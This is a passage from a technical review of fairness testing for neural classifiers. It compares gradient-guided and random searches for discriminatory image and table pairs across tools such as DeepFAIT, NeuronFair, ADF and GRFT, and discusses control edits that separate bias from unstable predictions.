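| Age, race | 25.29% | 30.56% | 32.61% | 34.76% |
| Age, gender | 26.56% | 30.27% | 33.20% | 33.20% |

Random pairs scored higher than gradient pairs on DeepImportance in all four settings, and noise pairs scored higher than gradient pairs in three. The differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that DeepImportance suits fairness testing less well because it considers each image alone and ignores how the two images in a pair compare. But if the gradient method produced more varied behaviour in general, it should probably have led on DeepImportance too. Its lead elsewhere seems to be specific to differences within pairs.

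### Equal sets cannot show which method finds more

The coverage figures don't show which method finds discriminatory pairs faster, because Zhang and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs from each method, regardless of how many attempts it took to collect them. If the gradient method had needed 12,000 attempts and random generation a million, the figures could have been exactly the same, as they could if random generation had been faster. Counting the attempts or timing each method would settle this, and both are easy to do during such an experiment.

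The comparison with natural pairs has a different problem, because those sets could be smaller. For gender on the face recogniser, Zhang and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 natural discriminatory pairs and used all of them. Larger sets tend to fill more bins, so the gradient method, which beat natural pairs in 18 of 20 comparisons, may owe part of its advantage to the number of pairs. Noise, however, added less coverage than the natural pairs even where it had the advantage of more pairs.

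If random generation and noise filled their sets of 10,000, they must have split very many pairs of full-size photographs. In a linear classifier, this would be nearly impossible except for pairs that start very close to the boundary. Either real networks would then be much more sensitive to undirected changes than the linear calculation suggests, or the seed photographs would include many borderline cases. The number of different people in each set would help to decide between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it. They also do not say in how many pairs the network still recognised at least one face correctly.

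### An implausibly accurate age classifier

The gradient method most clearly did best on the age classifier, but that classifier's reported accuracy is oddly high. Zhang and colleagues report 96.08 percent, while other results on FairFace are far lower. Age bands are hard to predict from a photograph because a person of 39 looks much like a person of 40.

*FairFace* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports 53.6 percent accuracy in classifying age for a network trained on it. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports 80 percent for a vision-language model fine-tuned on the task, which beat GPT-4o and an earlier FairFace classifier. That test had only five broad age groups, which should make it considerably easier than one with nine. Even so, the model correctly classified only 54 percent of people aged 10 to 19. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*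 (2026) found that a FairFace classifier chose the right broad age group for about 86 percent of the faces in another dataset, and most of its errors were between neighbouring groups.

These tests used different photographs and age groups, so their results can't be compared exactly with 96.08 percent. But predicting nine age bands almost perfectly would be a remarkable result for a ResNet-50 in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues do not present it as one. The simplest explanation is that they measured accuracy on the training photographs, or on a test set that included some of them.

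The size of the test set is puzzling as well. *MiVOLO* (2023), which describes a later age estimator, reports that FairFace's validation set has 10,954 photographs. For one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 unfair samples from their original test photographs. If those were separate gender pairs from the standard validation set, the edit must have changed the predicted age band in at least 46 percent of all pairs. That rate is possible but would be very high for such an accurate classifier. Otherwise, they must have used a different split or counted both members of each pair.

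A network that has memorised its training photographs may respond to perturbations differently from one that has learned to estimate age, which could affect the comparison. The face recogniser doesn't have this problem, since its 97.28 percent accuracy is believable when each celebrity has many photographs. On that network, the gradient method was ahead in six of ten comparisons, which is only weak evidence that it is better.

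### Counts from face detectors

For actual counts of discriminatory pairs on images, the best source is NeuronFair. Zheng and colleagues built one face detector on VGG-16, with 60,000 faces from CelebA and 60,000 pictures of other things, and another on ResNet-50, with 10,000 faces from LFW and 10,000 other pictures. A pair was discriminatory if the detector found a face in one image and not in the other. They compared NeuronFair with ADF and EIDIG, using all the face photographs as starting points:

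| Discriminatory pairs (success rate) | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 1,087 (11.58%) | 2,895 (12.50%) | 10,578 (69.90%) |
| CelebA, race | 11,908 (33.54%) | 25,180 (59.87%) | 51,529 (90.15%) |
| LFW, gender | 1,204 (33.20%) | 1,105 (40.10%) | 3,950 (61.40%) |
| LFW, race | 2,269 (31.70%) | 5,304 (62.40%) | 5,457 (64.17%) |

NeuronFair found the most pairs in every setting, but its lead varied widely. For gender on CelebA, it found almost ten times as many pairs as ADF and nearly four times as many as EIDIG. For race on LFW, it found only 3 percent more than EIDIG, with almost the same success rate. Zheng and colleagues report that it found 4.34 times as many pairs as ADF overall and 2.07 times as many as EIDIG. These are ratios of the totals, and 72 percent of NeuronFair's total comes from one setting, race on CelebA.

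These counts are more meaningful than most counts from tabular data because Zheng and colleagues used only the broad first stage of the search, which stops working on a photograph once it yields a discriminatory pair. If each photograph was a starting point only once, every pair comes from a different photograph, and NeuronFair succeeded with about 18 percent of the CelebA faces for gender and 86 percent for race, compared with 2 and 20 percent for ADF.

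Dividing each count by its success rate also shows why ADF did so badly for gender on CelebA. It generated only about 9,400 distinct pairs, although 60,000 faces were available. EIDIG generated about 23,200 and NeuronFair about 15,100. Vanishing gradients may have stalled many of ADF's searches. If so, much of NeuronFair's advantage comes from getting the search moving. But NeuronFair must have another advantage too, because EIDIG generated more pairs and still found far fewer discriminatory ones.

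All three methods found more discriminatory pairs for race than for gender. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because race depends mainly on skin colour, whereas gender involves hair, makeup and face shape. But a person would see the same skin colour in both images of a noise-edited pair. A simpler possibility is that flipping the race classifier's prediction changed more of the features that the detector uses.

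These results don't show whether a gradient is necessary, since all three methods use one. Zheng and colleagues left out Aequitas, which relies on random search, because ADF and EIDIG had done much better on neural networks in earlier tests on tables with at most a few hundred columns. Random search could do even worse with the 12,288 colour values in their face images, but the study didn't test this, and a random baseline would have been easy to add.

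LIMI avoids gradients, but its image experiment has no baseline. Xiao and colleagues spent an hour testing a smile detector, a ResNet-50 network trained on CelebA, and found 1.4 discriminatory pairs per second, with a success rate of roughly 10 percent. NeuronFair's success rate for gender was 69.90 percent, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the tools tested different classifiers with different kinds of edit. Running both tools on the same smile detector with the same edited faces would give a much more informative comparison.

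### What retraining on the pairs achieved

Another way to judge a method is by whether its pairs help repair the classifier. Developers add the discriminatory pairs to the training data and train the network further, hoping it will learn to classify both images in a pair the same way.

Zhang and colleagues used only gradient pairs when they retrained the age classifier. The gains they report for selection by cosine similarity therefore come from a comparison of two ways to choose among those pairs, not of the three ways to generate them. They had already generated random and noise pairs, but it is unknown whether retraining on those would have worked as well. The retrained networks lost at most 1.44 percent in accuracy.

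They measured the improvement on 20,000 samples that the original network had treated unfairly, a quarter of them natural and the rest from the three generators. This test set makes any kind of retraining look better than it is. Many of the generated pairs lie just on either side of the old decision boundary, so even a small random shift of the boundary would put both images of some pairs on the same side. The same shift could separate other pairs that the network had previously classified alike, but the test set contains none of those. The difference between the two selection rules is less affected, because both benefit in the same way.

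Zheng and colleagues did compare methods. They retrained the face detectors on all the pairs that each method had found, then measured bias and the detection rate. Their bias score is the area under a curve that shows how many neurons respond strongly to the attribute edit, so lower is better. Two of the four settings are the most useful:

| | Before | After ADF pairs | After EIDIG pairs | After NeuronFair pairs |
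|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender: bias score | 0.359 | 0.333 | 0.309 | 0.165 |
| CelebA, gender: detection rate | 99.83% | 97.20% | 95.40% | 98.40% |
| LFW, race: bias score | 0.425 | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.224 |
| LFW, race: detection rate | 99.56% | 98.10% | 96.40% | 99.10% |

Over all four settings, the average bias score fell by 53.77 percent with NeuronFair's pairs, 10.90 percent with EIDIG's and 8.06 percent with ADF's. On CelebA, part of the difference could be due to quantity, since NeuronFair supplied nearly ten times as many gender pairs as ADF. But the kind of pair must matter as well, because for race on LFW, EIDIG supplied 5,304 pairs and NeuronFair 5,457, yet the score fell by 7 percent with EIDIG's pairs and 47 percent with NeuronFair's.

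However, the bias score favours NeuronFair, because NeuronFair searches for images that make the most responsive neurons differ, and the score counts responsive neurons. Training on such images should reduce the score fairly directly, whether or not the detector's decisions become more equal. On tables, Zheng and colleagues found that the score ranked networks in the same order as the share of random rows that were discriminatory. This is good evidence that the score measures something relevant. For images, they report no comparable measure, such as the share of edited photographs on which the retrained detector still changes its decision.

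Retraining also lowered the detection rate from 99.83 to 98.40 percent, which means that errors rose from about two to 16 per 1,000 pictures. With EIDIG's pairs, they rose to 46. A face detector may run on millions of pictures, so a developer would want to know whose faces the new errors affect before accepting the lower detection rate.

### Newer tests leave out the perturbation

Researchers who test vision-language models mostly edit the attribute, show the model the edited images and compare the answers, rather than use the random, gradient or noise methods. Their results show how much unequal treatment a tester can find without a search, but not which of the three methods would find more.

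An early example is the occupation test by Lui and colleagues, who used sets of four pictures that differ in the person's apparent race. They tested FLAVA and three versions of CLIP, models that score how well a picture fits a caption. To classify a picture, they scored it against captions such as "a photo of a chef" and converted the scores into probabilities.

Their fairness metric uses the probability that the model assigns to the true occupation. For each set of four pictures, they calculated the standard deviation of this probability, then subtracted the median across all sets from 1. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.80 have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and a model with that median would score 0.92. Because the metric measures only consistency, a model that assigned "doctor" a probability of 0.10 in every picture of a doctor would score 1, although it would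 rarely be right.

The choice of labels made a large difference:

| | Fairness metric, easy labels | Accuracy, easy labels | Fairness metric, hard labels | Accuracy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 0.990 | 92.0% | 0.983 | 90.1% |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 0.983 | 95.2% | 0.884 | 68.6% |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 0.998 | 98.9% | 0.849 | 79.8% |
| CLIP (LAION-400M) | 0.997 | 98.3% | 0.835 | 75.1% |

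With easy labels, such as "doctor", "nurse" and "pilot", all four models looked almost perfectly fair. Lui and colleagues then used labels that are harder to tell apart, such as "doctor" and "physician assistant", and the fairness scores of the CLIP models fell sharply. A picture of someone in a white coat may not show which job the person has, but the model's uncertainty should be the same whatever the person's race. Hard labels bring the pictures closer to the decision boundary, as a shared perturbation is meant to do, but without changing the pictures.

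With the hard labels, accuracy was 6.09 percentage points lower for pictures of Black people than for pictures of Caucasian people, and about 3.2 points lower for East Asian and Indian people. Two of the CLIP models labelled Black chefs as line cooks about twice as often as Caucasian chefs. Some differences went the other way. For example, the LAION-400M version was 12 percent more accurate for Indian and East Asian doctors than for Caucasian ones. Because the inpainting redrew the whole person, clothes or expression could explain part of these gaps. Poor image quality is a less likely cause, because most misclassified pictures in a sample checked by Lui and colleagues resembled the correctly classified ones.

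Chen and colleagues used a much better editor, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and changed only the face. They made ten versions of each of 48 photographs, covering five races and two genders. After quality control, 97.9 percent of the edited pictures showed the intended race and gender. They also checked whether small changes in expression or mismatches between an edited face and an unedited body affected their findings.

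In one of their tasks, the model saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose who appeared to earn more, who appeared better educated, or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Ten versions of each photograph make 45 pairs, and there were 2,160 pairs in total for each question. Unlike in an ordinary individual discrimination test, the model can't answer that the two people are equal. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, and discrimination has to be judged from choices that follow the same pattern across many photographs.

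To rule out a bias towards the first picture, Chen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and kept only the pairs for which the model chose the same picture both times. They discarded 19.2 percent of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. If the models had answered at random, their two choices would have differed half the time, so they must have been responding to something in the pictures.

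Which gender the models favoured depended on the question. They tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to favour men, but the pattern was weaker and more mixed for Qwen and Llama. On income, the models often favoured white men and ranked Black women below almost every other group. A single score for "gender bias" would have hidden much of this, since a preference for men on one question could cancel a preference for women on another.

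Chen and colleagues calculate a group's win rate from the pairs that contain at least one member of the group. The win rate is the share of those pairs in which the model chose a member. Some pairs contain two men, so a man always wins them, and a model with no preference would give men a win rate above 50 percent. With five male and five female versions, the rate would be (10 + 12.5)/35, or about 64 percent. For their main gender comparison, they avoid this by pairing a man and a woman of the same race, so a model with no preference would give each a win rate of 50 percent.

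Testing without pairs can reveal even larger gaps, but their causes are harder to identify. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion and ran three gender classifiers on them. With the older version and a neutral prompt, the classifier DeepFace classified 99.6 percent of the men correctly, but only 51.1 percent of the women. When the prompt asked for a "happy" woman, the figure was 68.7 percent, and for an "unhappy" one it was 11.3 percent. The classifier trained on FairFace was correct for at least 91.3 percent of the women under every prompt.

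The happy and unhappy women have different faces, so the gap between them may not come from their expressions. Doh and colleagues noticed that the newer version of Stable Diffusion made unhappy women look older and less groomed, without makeup. The generator may also have given some of them features that people would read as male, which would make the prompt's label wrong. Editing gender would not help, because a gender classifier should change its answer when the gender changes. Useful pairs would show the same woman with and without a smile, or with and without makeup.

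## Does the advantage of gradients hold against better random search?

DeepFAIT does not establish which method finds more discriminatory pairs, but researchers have made that comparison many times on tabular data and text. In those comparisons, gradient search found far more pairs than the early random tools, but much of the difference was due to the rows from which the random tools started. Since 2022, better-designed searches without gradients have matched or outperformed gradient search.

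### ADF's two stages

ADF starts with a global stage, which looks for discriminatory rows in many parts of the data. It sorts the training rows into clusters, takes starting rows from each cluster in turn, and moves each one up to 10 steps towards the decision boundary. A local stage then makes up to 1,000 small changes around every discriminatory row the global stage found.

ADF uses the gradient to change a prediction in the global stage, and to keep both predictions the same in the local stage, where the pair is already discriminatory. The local stage therefore favors columns that hardly affect either prediction. The probability of choosing a column is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the sizes of its slopes at x and x′. If three columns have sums of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their probabilities are 3, 16 and 81 percent. ADF then moves the chosen value up or down by 1 at random, so even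 its local stage is partly a random search. In a census example from Zhang and colleagues, weekly working hours had a probability of 61 percent, and changing 41 hours to 40 gave another discriminatory pair.

### Large gains on tables, smaller ones on text

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas, which relies on random changes, in six settings. Both tools had 1,000 attempts in the global stage (600 for the small credit table) and 1,000 more around each discriminatory row:

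| Table and protected attribute | Found by Aequitas | Found by ADF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 42.5 |
| Census, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 29.4 |
| Census, gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 16.3 |
| Bank marketing, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 40.8 |
| Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 6.1 |
| Credit, gender | 4,996 | 73,497 | 14.7 |

The average ratio is 25, the figure Zhang and colleagues report, but dividing ADF's total by Aequitas's total gives 17. As in the NeuronFair paper's counts, much of the lead came from generating more rows, since ADF's success rate was only 2.2 times as high (40.89 percent against 18.22 percent). For age on the census table, ADF's global stage found 658 discriminatory rows and Aequitas's found 101. The local stage can make another 1,000 attempts for each of those rows, so a lead in the global stage grows in the local stage.

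ADF also outperformed Aequitas when each stage was tested separately. In the global stage, it found 8.9 times as many discriminatory rows on average. In the local stage, when both tools started from the same rows, it found 2.5 times as many.

The experiments on text isolate the gradient's effect better, because the random baseline started from the same texts as ADF. The classifiers label online comments as toxic or harmless, and the protected attribute is a word for a country, ethnic group, race or religion. The baseline replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, while ADF uses the gradient to choose both the word and the synonym. Across 16 settings, ADF found 4.4 times as many discriminatory texts as the baseline in the global stage and 2.68 times as many after the local stage. ADF's success rate in the local stage was 91.7 percent, compared with 82.69 percent for random changes.

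In one of the 16 settings, the gradient helped mainly by supplying more starting texts for the local stage. Among 1,000 Wikipedia comments that mention a country, 31 were already discriminatory. The baseline's random changes found 29 more, and ADF found 131 more. From these, the local stage produced 47,094 discriminatory texts for the baseline and 145,481 for ADF. That is about 785 for each of the baseline's 60 starting texts and 898 for each of ADF's 162, a difference of only 14 percent.

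How a search uses the gradient also matters. A second version of ADF estimates the effect of many word swaps instead of first choosing one word, and its global stage found about 11 times as many discriminatory texts as random changes did. Considering both texts in a pair, instead of attacking one alone, added only about 20 percent in either version.

Zhang and Zhang report in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) that EIDIG, their refinement of ADF, found 19.11 percent more discriminatory rows than ADF at a little over twice the speed.

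### Better starting rows help random search most

Besides the gradient, Aequitas and ADF differ in their starting rows, which Aequitas draws at random and ADF takes from clusters. Ma, Tian and colleagues gave both tools better starting rows in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022). Their method trains a second copy of the classifier on data with changed protected values, then looks for real rows on which the two classifiers disagree. The original classifier is likely to discriminate on these rows, which can be checked quickly. Of 1,000 rows chosen this way, 41.5 percent were discriminatory on average, compared with 11.2 percent of rows from clusters and 4.1 percent of random rows.

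Each tool had up to 100 starting rows and 100 local attempts around each. The averages over seven settings were:

| | Original starting rows | Better starting rows |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| ADF's lead | 29 times | 1.3 times |

With better starting rows, Aequitas came close to ADF's results with its original rows, and in one setting it slightly beat the improved ADF. ADF still had a clear lead on the bank table, where it found 1.8 times as many discriminatory cases. Most of ADF's 29-fold lead in this experiment therefore came from Aequitas's poor starting rows. A tester can get better rows without gradients, in under three seconds on average, but must have the training data and be able to train another classifier.

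### Many short searches beat a few long ones

Quan, Li and colleagues, in *Dissecting Global Search* (2025), asked how a tester should divide a fixed number of local attempts. They allowed 100,000 attempts in total and varied the number of discriminatory rows from which the local stage started:

| Starting rows × attempts around each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
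| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

All three tools found between 56 and 61 percent more discriminatory rows when they divided the same number of attempts among 500 starting rows instead of 100. A long search around one row has diminishing returns. With ADF, 200 attempts around a row gave 55 discriminatory rows, while 1,000 attempts gave about 177. Quan and colleagues conclude that the global stage is the bottleneck, because it limits the number of places where a local search can start.

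The budget doesn't count the steps needed to find the starting rows. This omission is small for ordinary classifiers. ADF's global stage found about 360 discriminatory rows per 1,000 attempted, so finding 500 would take at most about 14,000 steps. On the fairest repaired classifiers, it found only 63 per 1,000, so finding 500 could take 79,000 steps. That is too many to ignore, though it also makes a better global stage more valuable.

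### A genetic search without gradients

Quan and colleagues built their own tool, GRFT, around this finding. Its global stage is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting and recombining them:

1. Make 100 random variations of a starting row.
2. Score each variation by how much the classifier's output probabilities change when only the protected attribute changes.
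3. If any of the variations are discriminatory, keep all of them and stop.
4. Otherwise, combine values from high-scoring variations, change some at random, and repeat for up to about 10 generations.

This score rewards a wider gap between the two outputs, unlike DeepFAIT's gradient rule. GRFT's local stage is plain random search. It moves one randomly chosen value up or down by 1, keeps the new row if it is discriminatory, and otherwise returns to the previous row.

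The comparison covered ordinary classifiers and several kinds that earlier methods had repaired. One repair method, Faire, weakens the influence of neurons linked to the protected attribute. Another trains the classifier on copies of each row with the protected value flipped. The averages were:

| | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers: rows found | 145,420 | 138,038 | 358,843 |
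| Ordinary classifiers: seconds | 11,457 | 33,528 | 68 |
| Repaired with Faire: rows found | 90,517 | 82,228 | 278,344 |
| Repaired with Faire: seconds | 8,728 | 22,142 | 84 |
| Trained on flipped copies: rows found | 840 | 2,011 | 7,217 |
| Trained on flipped copies: seconds | 2,716 | 13,716 | 50 |

On the classifiers repaired with Faire, GRFT found 3.07 times as many discriminatory rows as EIDIG in 0.96 percent of the time. EIDIG found more in some tests, although Quan and colleagues write that GRFT consistently did better. On the ordinary classifier for the bank table, EIDIG found 257,761 rows and GRFT found 138,389. EIDIG also found more when the census test changed age and race together.

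Genetic search is not enough by itself. An earlier tool, ExpGA, uses a genetic algorithm in the local stage and averaged only 13,827 rows on the ordinary classifiers. Quan and colleagues attribute this to its global stage, which supplies few good starting rows.

They also combined stages from different tools on the census table, with 1,000 starting rows and 100 local attempts around each discriminatory row:

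| Global stage | Local stage | Rows found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Random | 13,079 | 1.8 |
| Genetic | EIDIG's gradient search | 23,039 | 705.8 |
| EIDIG's gradient search | Random | 2,340 | 22.4 |

After the same genetic stage, searching with the gradient found 76 percent more rows than random search in the same number of local attempts, so the gradient still gave better guidance. But it took 394 times as long. A tester with a fixed amount of time would do much better with random search, while one who pays for each query to the classifier might prefer the gradient.

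The difference in time may be partly due to how the tools were programmed. GRFT runs many rows through the classifier at once, whereas the gradient tools handled them separately. Quan and colleagues say that batching is difficult for gradient tools, but deep-learning software routinely calculates gradients for whole batches during training. One gradient usually takes only a few times as much computation as one prediction, so calculating gradients can't by itself explain a 394-fold difference.

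The number of global attempts was also unequal. GRFT generates about 1,000 candidates per starting row (a population of 100 over about 10 generations), while a gradient search takes at most 10 steps and stops at its first success. GRFT's larger count therefore includes many variants of the same row.

### How much is the gradient itself worth?

Du and Chen removed the difference in quantity by having every tool generate 10,000 distinct rows. On the Adult census table with a five-layer network, an average of 33 percent of the rows from the gradient tools ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair were discriminatory, compared with 25 percent for three black-box tools, which guide their searches without gradients. The gradient tools' average was 1.3 times as high, the same ratio as between ADF and Aequitas with better starting rows. Du and Chen also adapted the gradient tools to logistic regression, a much simpler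 classifier. There, the averages were 17 percent for the gradient tools and 16 percent for the black-box tools.

Their own addition, CausalFT, uses the data to identify the column that the protected attribute most strongly affects, such as marital status when the attribute is age. The two rows may differ in both columns during the search, but the tool repairs or discards any final pair that breaks the ordinary definition. CausalFT improved the results in 93 percent of 1,296 comparisons, which included measures of group fairness. In one case, it raised NeuronFair's count from 3,020 to 3,440 out of 10,000. It helped both gradient and black-box tools, so gradients are only one source of useful guidance.

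Testers also don't need access to the classifier's weights to use gradient guidance on tables. MAFT, the tool by Wang and colleagues, follows EIDIG's procedure but estimates the gradients from the classifier's outputs. Across seven tables, MAFT found 5.58 percent more discriminatory rows than EIDIG and ran 15.91 percent slower, though neither difference was statistically significant. It found almost 15 times as many discriminatory rows as Aequitas.

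MAFT worked well when it estimated the slope by moving a value a whole unit, the smallest real change in these tables. This amounts to raising each column by one unit in turn and measuring how the prediction changes, which takes one extra prediction per column, or 137 for the widest table in the study. So on tables, trying changes directly provides most of what a gradient offers.

Random trials can still miss very rare discrimination. *Concolic testing* runs a network on a real input, records the conditions that determined the input's path through the network, and uses a solver to find an input that takes another path. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, this method found a discriminatory pair in 23 of 25 networks. For four of those 23, random sampling had estimated the share of discriminatory rows as zero. Concolic testing also found pairs in networks already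 retrained with examples from ADF and EIDIG. But it looks for one pair at a time and can take hours on a small network, so its results don't show which method would find the most pairs.

### From table columns to pixels

Quan and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes closest to a direct comparison of gradient and random search on images. They tested a ResNet-50 smile detector on 1,000 CelebA faces, changed the gender with adversarial noise as in NeuronFair, and used only the global stage. GRFT's random changes altered 10 to 50 pixels at a time by one level.

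| | Discriminatory pairs | Seconds | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 16 | 3,501 | 219 |
| EIDIG | 16 | 3,526 | 220 |
| NeuronFair | 87 | 2,640 | 30 |
| LIMI | 75 | 647 | 8.6 |
| GRFT | 543 | 2,879 | 5.3 |

GRFT has the highest count, but one photograph can contribute many of its pairs. If it used the same population size as on tabular data, six photographs could supply all 543. NeuronFair stops at its first success with each photograph, so its 87 pairs probably show 87 different faces. The table doesn't give the number of photographs that GRFT split, so it can't show which tool found discrimination against more people.

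GRFT's perturbations were also much smaller, with an average length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 8.25, against more than 280 for the three gradient tools. If the unit is one brightness level, 8.25 corresponds to changing about 68 colour values by one level each. A change that small could hardly make the classifier label the two images in a pair differently unless the attribute edit had already left the pair almost on the decision boundary. GRFT therefore seems to have searched thoroughly around borderline photographs rather than moved ordinary pairs to the boundary.

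The number of dimensions suggests that random search would struggle to do that with full-size photographs, though this is an inference. A row with 12 unprotected columns allows only 24 single steps up or down, so 100 random variations can reveal much of what a gradient would. A photograph with 150,528 colour values allows 301,056 such steps, and each has almost no effect alone. In a linear classifier, the gradient's advantage over a random step is 475-fold with that many values but would be only about fourfold with 12. Selection over 10 generations can combine some useful changes, but it has far too few trials to learn the best direction for every pixel. The number of dimensions is also a problem for MAFT, because the altered copies it needs to estimate one gradient of one photograph would take up about 90 gigabytes.

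Searching a face generator's latent space could remove much of this difficulty. LIMI uses a Progressive GAN, which normally builds a face from 512 numbers. Changing one number can alter the whole picture, so random changes produce different faces, whereas random changes to pixels mostly cancel out. Quan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the ordinary classifiers for tables, LIMI found 8 percent as many discriminatory rows as EIDIG, but on photographs it found almost five times as many pairs in less than a fifth of the time. The comparison is loose, since LIMI edits gender differently and the time excludes training the generator.

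Gradients could also guide a latent search. Under the linear calculation, a gradient step over 512 numbers still has about 28 times the effect of a random one. But a black-box tester could estimate that gradient with 513 generated faces, which is manageable, so access to the classifier's weights would matter much less than in a pixel search.

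## When does a changed prediction show discrimination?

If a classifier labels the two pictures in a pair differently, the pair is discriminatory by definition. That doesn't establish that the classifier treated someone worse because of race or gender, since a label can change for other reasons. The prediction may be so unstable that almost any edit would change it. The edit may have altered more than the protected attribute, or it may have changed the correct answer too. Some pairs also don't resemble any images the classifier would receive in use.

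### Unstable predictions

Close to the decision boundary, a tiny difference is enough to give two pictures different predictions. Suppose a smile classifier gives the pictures in a seed pair probabilities of 0.700 and 0.699, so that the attribute edit changed the probability by only 0.001. A shared perturbation can still put the two pictures on opposite sides of the boundary, as in the earlier linear example. Nearly any edit, such as moving an earring, would change the probability slightly, and a sufficiently fine search could then find a perturbation that separates the pair.

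The search tools rely on predictions being easy to change near the decision boundary. Xiao and colleagues expect a change of protected attribute to change most predictions there, and Zhang and colleagues note that pushing the seeds towards the boundary makes them less robust. This is a sensible way to collect pairs, but it means that a large collection is weak evidence that gender affects the classifier's predictions more than earrings do.

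A control can separate these possibilities. The tester makes an equally large edit to something unprotected, such as the background, and runs the same test. If the gender edit changes 15 percent of the answers and the background edit changes 14 percent, the classifier is mainly unstable. If the background edit changes only 3 percent, there is much stronger evidence that the classifier is responding to gender. As a second control, the tester runs the photograph through the image generator without asking for any change, and compares the edited picture with this reconstruction instead of the original. This removes most of the differences that come from the generator. Zhang and colleagues report neither control for DeepFAIT.

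### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough use of such a control, though on text rather than images. In *Compared to What?*, they gave 919 medical exam questions, each about a patient, to the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent of the time when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. Because the two rates are so close, the first is not strong evidence of gender bias.

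A control edit has to alter as much of the input as the edit being tested. On one question, whether a patient could manage at home, a smaller model changed 6 percent of its answers when paraphrasing altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when paraphrasing altered 60 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore used paraphrases that altered as much text as the original edits when they re-analysed an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect from the original edits than from paraphrasing, and none of the five involved gender.

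That study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Some paraphrases may also have changed the medical meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict. Yang and colleagues therefore say that they could not distinguish the effect of gender from that of paraphrasing, not that gender had no effect. Their method can detect a strong effect. When they asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

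Yang and colleagues also found a real gender effect that barely showed in flip counts. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would take a borderline probability from 55 to 43 percent. But most of the biographies were far from borderline, and swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Flip rates can therefore understate a bias as well as exaggerate it. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which tests language models with changed demographic details, likewise warns that a flip need not reflect a stereotype and that a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness.

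An unstable model can still harm a patient whose prediction changes with gender. Finding that a model is unstable matters mostly for deciding how to repair it, because making it ignore gender would leave it almost as unreliable as before.

### Controls on photographs

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, used both kinds of control on faces. They trained a classifier to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity "attractive", then changed hair colour and skin tone with a GAN. They compared each edited picture with a reconstruction from the same generator. They also mirrored and brightened the photographs as further baselines.

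They also measured the direction of the changes:

bias = share of pictures that change to "attractive" − share that change to "not attractive"

| Change to the picture | Labels changed | Share of these that became "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
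| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

The direction of the flips is good evidence that the classifier favours pale skin. About 94 percent of the flips in the two pale-skin rows were towards "attractive", while the flips from brightening the whole picture went both ways equally often. Instability does not explain such a consistent direction, and lighter pixels probably don't either, because brightening had no such effect. The flip rates alone don't show this preference, since changing skin tone flipped predictions no more often than brightening did. Those rates are only roughly comparable, because Dash and colleagues did not match the brightness change to the skin edit in size.

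Measuring the direction of changed predictions can also miss discrimination. A classifier that favours women in half the photographs and men in the other half would have a bias of zero, just as opposite decisions cancelled out in the loan example. A low score therefore doesn't rule out discrimination, though a high score is still informative.

Vision-language models can be unstable too. Chen and colleagues mirrored their edited photographs and asked the models again for the person's salary bracket and education level. About 18 percent of the salary answers and 9 percent of the education answers changed. These rates are rough, since their confidence intervals are consistent with samples of about 80 answers. The differences between groups did not change significantly. A single changed salary answer in such a test is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, but a pattern across many photographs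 can still be detectable despite the instability.

Jung and colleagues ran another useful comparison, though for a different purpose. Their ordinary blond-hair classifier changed its answer on 10.26 percent of the pairs that differed in sex, and on 15.27 percent when they edited hair length instead. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different photographs and longer hair makes its colour easier to see. Still, the 10.26 percent doesn't show that sex influences this classifier more than other visible features do.

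### Edits that change something else

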